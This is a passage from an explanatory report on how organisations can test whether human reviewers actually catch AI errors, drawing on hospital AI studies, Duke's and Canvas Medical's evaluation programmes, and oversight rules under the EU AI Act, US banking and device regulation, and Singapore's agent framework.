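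These comparisons take a long time or a larger sample. The insurer would need about 2,700 claims from each period, more than a year's worth at 200 a month, to tell an error rate of 7.7% from one of 5.8% by the usual statistical standards. It makes sense to keep the routine sample small and check many more claims when something looks wrong.

Hospital studies contain examples of such patterns. In *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, several AI products that look for bleeding in the head were right on 90.1% of scans, and radiologists who could see the AI's results were right on 99.5%. The AI made 338 errors, 293 of them false alarms, and the radiologists made 16, so the radiologists must have caught at least 322 of the AI's errors, a catch rate of 95% or more. The software was the weak part of this workflow, and improving it would mainly reduce the time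 spent dismissing false alarms.

The result was different in *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography*, where radiologists could use fracture-detection software at their discretion. The software alone was right in 94.1% of cases and the radiologists in 93.4%. The software found 57 fractures that the radiologists missed and missed 37 that they found. The radiologists may have rejected the software's correct findings, or they may never have looked at them. A log of when they opened the software's results would help to distinguish these two explanations.

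Those figures also imply, oddly, that the radiologists were right on all 68 cases the software got wrong, probably because the researchers counted a case as correct whenever the software and the radiologist agreed. Many organisations would do the same, because checking only disagreements saves work, but it misses any errors that the software and the person share. Even checking only disagreements can be a lot of work. In *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, a randomised trial, experts reviewed 26,505 of them.

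When the AI and a person disagree, a hospital can't tell which is wrong until someone checks. If it treats the human answer as ground truth, it will blame the AI for every disagreement. In *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, the software and the radiologist's report differed on 84% of 650 scans, and a specialist sided with the report in all but two of them. But in the rib fracture study, researchers re-examined 11 of the software's apparent false alarms, and CT scans confirmed that seven were real fractures the reports had missed. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of AI that extracts quality data from hospital records, in which people had made the mistake in nearly half of the disagreements.

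### Two programmes in use

Duke University's health system has built much of this around Scout, an AI tool that answers clinicians' questions about a patient's record and cites a source for each claim. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) covers 80,465 tasks by 2,635 users over 11 months. Clinicians can save a prompt for reuse, and the system logs each use with the answer, citations, cost, response time and any feedback. If a saved prompt proves faulty, staff can find out who used it.

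The evidence Duke requires for a saved prompt depends on how many people will use it. Someone using it alone only has to check each answer. For up to about five users, the prompt must succeed more than 85% of the time on accuracy, completeness and relevance across at least five patients. For up to about 20 users, a team must evaluate at least 30 runs, including for safety. Prompts approved for the whole health system undergo continuing automated checks. Two of the 752 saved prompts in use had reached that stage.

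Yeh and colleagues point out that nobody has independently validated these thresholds. With five patients, a prompt has to succeed for all five to score above 85%. A prompt that works for 70% of patients would succeed for all five about one time in six.

Staff found and fixed two serious defects before the wide launch in July 2026. Testing in May showed that the part of Scout that gathers evidence could, rarely, fail partway through a task. Scout checked for evidence only once, after that part finished, so a failure could in principle have let Scout answer without evidence. Engineers moved the check to just before the answer and now test for the fault before every release. Clinicians evaluating discharge summaries found the second defect: the model sometimes misread doses written out in words and added them up wrongly. The results looked plausible, and only people who knew how clinicians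 write such notes could spot the mistake. Duke instructed the model to copy medication details word for word and do no dose calculations, first for that task and then for all users.

Model use cost an estimated $130,898 over the study and about $10,400 in a typical week around and after the wide launch. The median cost per task fell from $1.35 in February 2026 to $0.27 in early August, partly because Duke removed the option to search a patient's entire history and set a two-year limit. The limit also changed the workflow, so a review should check whether answers now omit important older events.

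Canvas Medical's Hyperscribe turns recorded consultations into updates to a patient's chart. To evaluate it, 20 clinicians spent 919 hours over five months writing and checking scoring criteria for 823 cases, according to *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026). Computing for the tests cost $25,334. The paper's cost per set of criteria implies a rate of about $100 an hour, so the clinicians' time was worth roughly $92,000.

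Across seven versions, the median score rose from 84% to about 95%. Nearly all the improvement came in one step, when the company moved to newer underlying models. Three earlier rounds of changes to the instructions and structure had made almost no difference. Among 107 comments from clinicians using the product, the share reporting errors fell from 79% in September to 30% in December. The drop is consistent with real improvement, but clinicians may also have stopped reporting faults they had already mentioned.

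The comments revealed problems that test scores alone would have missed. For example, one clinician couldn't stop a paused recording without resuming it first, so the company redesigned the controls. However, the programme scored the AI's drafts, not the notes clinicians signed, and several of the researchers, including the lead author, work for the company.

Other studies suggest what a review of signed notes would add. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 5.3% of 356 AI-drafted notes contained an error that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. How many of these errors reach patients depends on whether clinicians catch them. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* gives a very small example of how often they do. One of 50 AI drafts described a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the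 six doctors who worked from that draft removed the passage, and the least experienced left it in. In *AI Scribe Safety*, Sorin and Klang (2026) argue for tracking errors even after a note is signed, because other people and AI tools copy and summarise signed notes.

Many organisations would struggle to pay for this review. *Got cash for the AI babysitter?*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that auditing two models at Stanford took eight to ten months. According to IHI, most health systems lack the staff or funding for comprehensive monitoring.

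### The written procedure and the actual work

These figures can be hard to explain without knowing what people actually do at work. The insurer's procedure might require the handler to read the file, compare it with the draft and sign. Safety researchers call this "work as imagined", as opposed to "work as done".

*From Algorithm to Bedside* describes AI tools that warn too late to help, interrupt at the wrong moment, or move work unnoticed from doctors to nurses and pharmacists. It recommends mapping, before and after launch, who uses a tool, when they see its output, how they act on it and what else they have to do at the time. Poursoltan and colleagues suggest interviews, surveys and direct observation to find workarounds that explain puzzling data.

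In the claims office, an observer could sit with several handlers for a few mornings, write down each step and ask about anything that departs from the procedure. Suppose she sees that the policy document takes 40 seconds to open, so on busy days handlers open it only for refusals. She also finds an assistant retyping handwritten forms because the tool misreads them. The insurer might already have known from the catch rate that handlers were missing mistakes, but not that making the document open faster could help. Its estimate of time saved left out the retyping because the assistant works in another department.

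Some departures from the procedure are improvements. If a handler phones claimants whenever a form is ambiguous, the insurer might do better to add the call to the procedure than to forbid it. The observer therefore needs to ask why people work as they do before anyone decides what to correct.

People tend to be more careful when someone is watching, so a few mornings of observation can't replace planted errors as a measure of the catch rate. The insurer can check whether observation changed the handlers' behavior by comparing logs from observed and ordinary mornings. If handlers open the policy document for every claim while the observer is there but for only half the following week, she has seen the procedure as written. She will then learn more by asking them what makes it hard to follow.

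## What laws and supervisors ask of organisations

Many rules require a person to oversee an AI system, but few require the organisation to check whether that person catches the system's mistakes. A handler who signs every draft unread would satisfy a rule that required only a reviewer. An insurer that planted errors, audited its letters and watched how its handlers actually work would do more than most laws and supervisors require.

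| Rules | Legal force | Must the organisation show that its reviewers catch errors? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Binding, but the main duties start in December 2027 | Not explicitly. Reviewers need competence, training, authority and support. |
| US bank guidance on models, April 2026 | Not binding | No. It deals with testing the model. |
| US framework for bank examiners, November 2026 | Creates no new duties for banks | No, but examiners may ask whether review works. |
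| US medical device law | Binding, mostly on manufacturers | Not in everyday use |
| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI guidance, 2025 | Voluntary | No. Hospitals monitor the tool and its results. |
| Singapore's framework for AI agents, 2026 | Voluntary | It recommends regular audits of human oversight. |

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act's duties on human oversight apply to high-risk systems. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the areas listed as high-risk include employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. Access to essential services covers judging whether someone can repay a loan, as when a bank's AI scores applicants for its loan officers.

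Article 14 applies to the provider of the scoring system, which has to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while the bank is using it. The provider can build safeguards into the product or tell the bank which ones to set up. As far as is appropriate for the system, the people overseeing it must be able to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when something goes wrong
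- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely

A screen that explains each score and lets the loan officer reject it would go some way towards meeting this list, but she could still accept every score.

Article 26 requires the deployer, here the bank, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. According to the European Commission's official summary, *Article 26*, deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system operates, keep its logs for at least six months, and report risks and incidents. Article 27 also requires lenders to assess the system's effect on people's rights before they first use it, and to describe their oversight arrangements in that assessment.

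Reviewers can't do the job without training and authority, so requiring both is better than requiring just a name on a form. But a bank could document all of this and keep six months of logs without knowing how many wrong scores its loan officers correct.

The Act's treatment of automation bias is also fairly weak, because knowing about the bias doesn't prevent it. The doctors in the Pakistan trial had trained in assessing AI output critically, but flawed advice still misled them.

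The strictest rule on review covers systems that identify people from a distance, for example by matching faces in a crowd to a watch list. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each person catches 60% of false matches and they make their mistakes independently, 16% get past both. The second person adds little if the same misleading resemblance fools them both. The Act does not require anyone to measure how much the second check helps.

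A supervisor could reasonably argue that "effectively" in Article 14 implies a need for evidence, since a provider can hardly know that people can oversee its system effectively if it has never tested them. The draft guidelines of May 2026 don't settle the point. According to Hogan Lovells, another law firm, they deal only with whether a system is high-risk, and guidelines on the duties of providers and deployers will follow later. The Commission appears not to have published those yet. Its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), published in July, concern Article 50 instead.

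Under the draft, the bank's system, like tools that monitor staff, remains high-risk even when a human makes the final decision. Otherwise the bank could avoid the oversight duties by having a loan officer sign whatever the system produced.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start for the listed areas on 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as lifts and toys, the new date is 2 August 2028.

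Even then, the claims office would probably fall outside them. The Act's list covers AI that assesses risk or sets prices for life and health insurance, but not AI that settles claims for burnt houses or damaged cars. The insurer would still have to consider data-protection law, which restricts important decisions that are wholly automated. Signing off on a decision without reading it may not count as human involvement.

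The Act treats a financial institution, such as the bank, as meeting the duty to monitor a system if it follows the internal governance rules in EU financial law. How well this works depends on whether those rules lead anyone to monitor the loan officers.

### What US bank guidance says about users

American bank supervisors have dealt with the use of models for much longer. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on *model risk*, the risk of harm from decisions based on models that are "incorrect or misused" (OCC, 2011). The guidance covered developing and using models, as well as validating them, which meant checking a model's design, monitoring it over time and comparing its outputs with what actually happened.

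Under the 2011 guidance, banks were also to look into why staff ignored or changed a model's output and to track how well those overrides turned out. If overrides were common or consistently improved on the model, that was often a sign that the model needed rebuilding.

The 2011 approach would have captured part of what the claims handler does. In the original example she changes 78 drafts, 60 of them rightly, so her overrides improve on the model. An analyst following that approach would see this and might send the model back to its developers. The analyst wouldn't find the 40 wrong drafts she signed, because she didn't override them. The guidance used the reviewer's behaviour to assess the model and didn't measure the errors she missed.

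On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance. The new text, in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), has no equivalent passage on overrides. It is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, but may also be relevant to smaller banks that rely heavily on complex models. Supervisors will not criticise a bank solely for not following it, but they can still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

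The new guidance describes users mostly as people who can help improve the model. They can share their knowledge of the business with developers, take part in testing, and give feedback that shapes later versions. They benefit from understanding a model's limits and supplementing its output with other information. The guidance notes that a sound, accurate model can still be very risky if a bank misuses it. To address this, it mainly says that a bank should do more analysis and review its controls before using a model for a new purpose.

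That would help when someone adopts a model to summarise documents and later uses it to rank them, but not when a loan officer uses the right model for the right purpose and has stopped reading.

Two parts of the guidance come closer to testing people. The first is *effective challenge*, in which independent experts criticise a model and have enough standing to get it changed. They examine the model as a whole, whereas a reviewer checks its outputs one at a time. The second concerns models whose design depends heavily on expert judgement, where comparing outputs with real outcomes helps to show how good that judgement was. This tests the judgement used to build the model, and the guidance does not require anyone to compare the loan officers' final decisions with the model's scores.

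Even this guidance doesn't cover the AI tools that banks are now adopting fastest. A footnote excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves each bank to choose suitable controls through its own risk management. The bank that tested Gemini and Llama on credit memos in the pilot described earlier could borrow ideas from the guidance but isn't within its scope.

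In the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin issued the same day, the agencies said they would publish a request for information "in the near future" about model risk and banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents. More than seven months later, they do not appear to have issued it. A separate FDIC request, described in FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*, is about how examiners inspect banks' technology. It invites comments on how to tell unsafe use of new tools from properly controlled experiments.

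### What bank examiners may ask

On 4 November, the OCC (2026) issued a framework for its examiners that covers much of what had been excluded. The framework is about "Super Intelligence", the US government's new name for artificial intelligence, so the term doesn't imply a machine cleverer than people.

It starts from what could go wrong in use. A simple rule-based agent that can make payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. This is a change from April, when the agencies left most rule-based software out of their definition of a model. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) concludes that giving an agent more authority can change its risk even if the underlying model stays the same. An inventory that recorded only model versions would miss this change.

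The framework also goes further than the April guidance on the reviewer's role. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that a person "on the loop" needs both the authority and the practical ability to intervene. According to the National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*, a reviewer may need expertise, information, capacity and the authority to reject, change or halt an action. Review may fail if the reviewer has too many approvals or too little time to intervene.

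An examiner can check some of this with simple arithmetic. Someone who has to approve 400 actions in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, without a break. If a proper check takes five minutes, they can't do one for every action. Like logged review times, this calculation can rule out good review but can't confirm it.

The OCC uses *assurance* to mean evidence that a bank's controls continue to work. Human review is one of the controls in its framework, so checking that reviewers catch mistakes would count as assurance. An examiner could ask how a bank knows that they do, and a bank that had tested them with planted errors would have an answer. The testing methods that the National Law Review lists, such as simulated attacks and using one AI to grade another, mainly test the AI. The framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it.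 Steptoe still advises banks to be ready to show that their controls are effective, and warns that just naming a reviewer may not be meaningful oversight.

American examiners may consider the degree of human oversight when they judge how risky a use of AI is, and the lowest of the four example risk tiers is for tools that people fully control. If an examiner took a bank's description of its reviewers at face value, a tool with an inattentive reviewer could look safer and get less scrutiny. The EU's draft guidelines avoid this problem by leaving the reviewer out of a system's classification. The American approach reflects the real risk more accurately, but only if someone has tested the review.

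The OCC's own document shows how easy it is to report only that someone reviewed the work. The OCC wrote it with help from AI and states in a footnote that a human reviewed, edited and approved the content, but readers can't tell from this how carefully that person read it.

In the United States, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors released an AI guide for examiners in September, with opening questions and a list of documents to request. National Law Review's *CSBS Releases Artificial Intelligence Supervisory Framework for State Examiners* reports that each state can decide how far to use it. The OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC have been questioning banks about AI agents, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), which draws on Reuters. They have asked how banks monitor and approve what agents do, how banks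 could shut agents down, and whether humans remain involved in key decisions. A bank could truthfully say that humans remain involved even if its reviewers catch no errors.

### Hospitals

US device law leaves some software for clinicians unregulated on the assumption that they will check it. Under a 2016 statute, software that gives clinicians recommendations can fall outside the definition of a medical device if, among other conditions, they can review the basis for each recommendation themselves and so need not rely mainly on the software. Tools that analyse scans don't qualify.

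The condition concerns what the software is meant to make possible, so its maker doesn't have to show that doctors on a busy ward read the reasons or that reading them helps. Explanations made no significant difference in the study of biased AI advice described earlier.

For tools that count as medical devices, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may review evidence about users before a product goes on sale. Makers of software that reads scans often submit studies in which clinicians read the same images with and without it. These studies test people and AI together, but only once, under study conditions, and with clinicians who may differ from those at the hospital that buys the product.

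After a device is sold, the law relies mainly on reports of harm. Manufacturers and hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have contributed to, including those that result from user error. But someone must first connect the harm to the device, and a cancer missed by both the software and the radiologist may look like an ordinary late diagnosis when it is found a year later. In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. The request placed no new duty on hospitals, but it included questions about how clinicians interact with the devices.

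In the same month, the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published voluntary guidance for hospitals with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems, technology companies and others. Under the guidance, hospitals should put someone in charge of AI, check tools for risks and bias, train staff, and monitor quality after a tool goes into use, more closely where a mistake could do more harm. They should also share reports of safety problems confidentially so that others can learn from them.

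Because this guidance covers the hospital using the tool, it is better placed than device law, which covers the product, to catch problems with local staffing or a badly designed local screen. But its monitoring is still mostly about how well the tool performs and how patients fare, so a hospital could follow it conscientiously without knowing how often its radiologists correct the software. Asking for more might achieve little at present if Robert Califf is right to doubt hospitals' capacity for testing.

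### Singapore's framework for AI agents

Singapore comes closest to asking for evidence about the reviewer. In January 2026 its government published a voluntary framework for organisations that use AI agents. The framework recommends limiting in advance what an agent can access and do, and choosing points where a person must approve the next step, such as before a payment or an irreversible action.

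Because people may come to trust an agent too much once it has worked well for a while, the framework recommends training reviewers to recognise the common ways agents fail and regularly auditing whether human oversight still works.

In the claims office, the natural checkpoint for an agent would be just before it pays a claimant. An audit that counted the handler's approvals would show none missing, even if the agent had opened last year's policy, as in the earlier example. An audit that planted a few claims with the wrong policy would show whether she noticed the error. The framework lets an organisation use either as its audit of oversight.

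### The case against requiring human oversight

All these approaches assume that requiring a reviewer helps or, at worst, does nothing. Ben Green, an American scholar of technology and public policy, argued in 2022 that it can do harm. He examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, such as those used in courts and welfare offices. Some banned fully automated decisions, some required that officials be free to overrule the algorithm, and some required officials' involvement to be "meaningful".

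Green starts with evidence, like that described earlier, that people are bad at oversight, and concludes that a rule relying on them protects the public much less than it appears to.

He thinks the appearance of protection also does damage, because the oversight rule can make a flawed system look legitimate. An agency that wants to use a doubtful algorithm can answer its critics by pointing to the official who makes the final decision. Without that official, the agency might have had to show that the algorithm was good enough, or abandon it.

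When something goes wrong, the same official is an obvious person to blame, although she didn't choose the algorithm, design the screen or set her workload. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

A State of Oregon form for documenting human review shows how this could happen with good intentions. Before releasing AI-assisted work, the reviewer should honestly be able to say, "If this is wrong, it's on me". The pledge may well make people read more carefully, but it also assigns responsibility in writing to the person with the least control over how often the AI is wrong. The form does mention leaders' accountability for decisions about risk, and higher-risk uses need concrete safeguards as well as the pledge.

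Green would move the burden of proof to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision at all. It would also have to provide evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works, and a promise that someone would be watching would not be enough. The public or its representatives would then review the case and could reject it.

In the claims office, this would mean that the insurer could not use the tool until it had shown that its handlers and the tool together make acceptable decisions. It could offer evidence from a trial like the one described earlier, comparing claims handled with and without the tool. Green was writing about governments, though, which owe the public an explanation that a private insurer may not owe. An insurance regulator could ask for the evidence without holding a public vote on it.

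The simplest answer from defenders of oversight duties is that people sometimes oversee AI well. The radiologists who worked with brain-bleed software caught nearly all its errors, and the reviewers of default judgments became more accurate with an AI assistant. These results weaken the general claim that people can't oversee AI, but not Green's demand for evidence, because they come from particular tasks and someone had to measure them.

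Sarah Sterz and colleagues argued in 2024 that, to oversee AI effectively, a person needs the power to change what happens, a good enough understanding of the system and the situation, enough self-control to act on that understanding, and suitable intentions. On this view, the failures Green describes often happen because these conditions weren't provided, and a law can require organisations to provide them. Article 26 partly does this by requiring competence, authority and support. An employer can provide training and authority directly, but can't as easily guarantee that someone will still be concentrating on the fiftieth draft of the day.

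The legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price object to judging reviewers only by the errors they correct. A person in the loop may also be there to give reasons, to treat someone with respect, to slow down a process that is moving too fast, or to keep things going when the machine fails. A claimant whose house has burnt down may want someone to listen to her even if the decision stays the same, and a catch rate doesn't measure that. The scholars don't defend every reviewer, and they want lawmakers to decide what the reviewer is for and then make sure the reviewer can do it. A catch rate is still the right measure for a reviewer whose purpose is to catch mistakes.

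The AI Act also partly addresses who is to blame for mistakes, because Articles 14 and 26 place duties on the provider and the deployer, not on the individual reviewer. A bank that gave its loan officer 72 seconds per case would struggle to argue that it had supported her. But the Act doesn't stop the bank from disciplining her for a mistake.

The remaining disagreement is about what would happen without the duty to have a reviewer. Green expects that an agency unable to rely on a nominal reviewer would have to prove its case for the algorithm or do without it. But a company under pressure to cut costs might keep the tool and drop the reviewer. Repealing an oversight rule would then remove a weak protection without replacing it, so his proposal depends on introducing the burden of proof before relaxing the duty, or at the same time.
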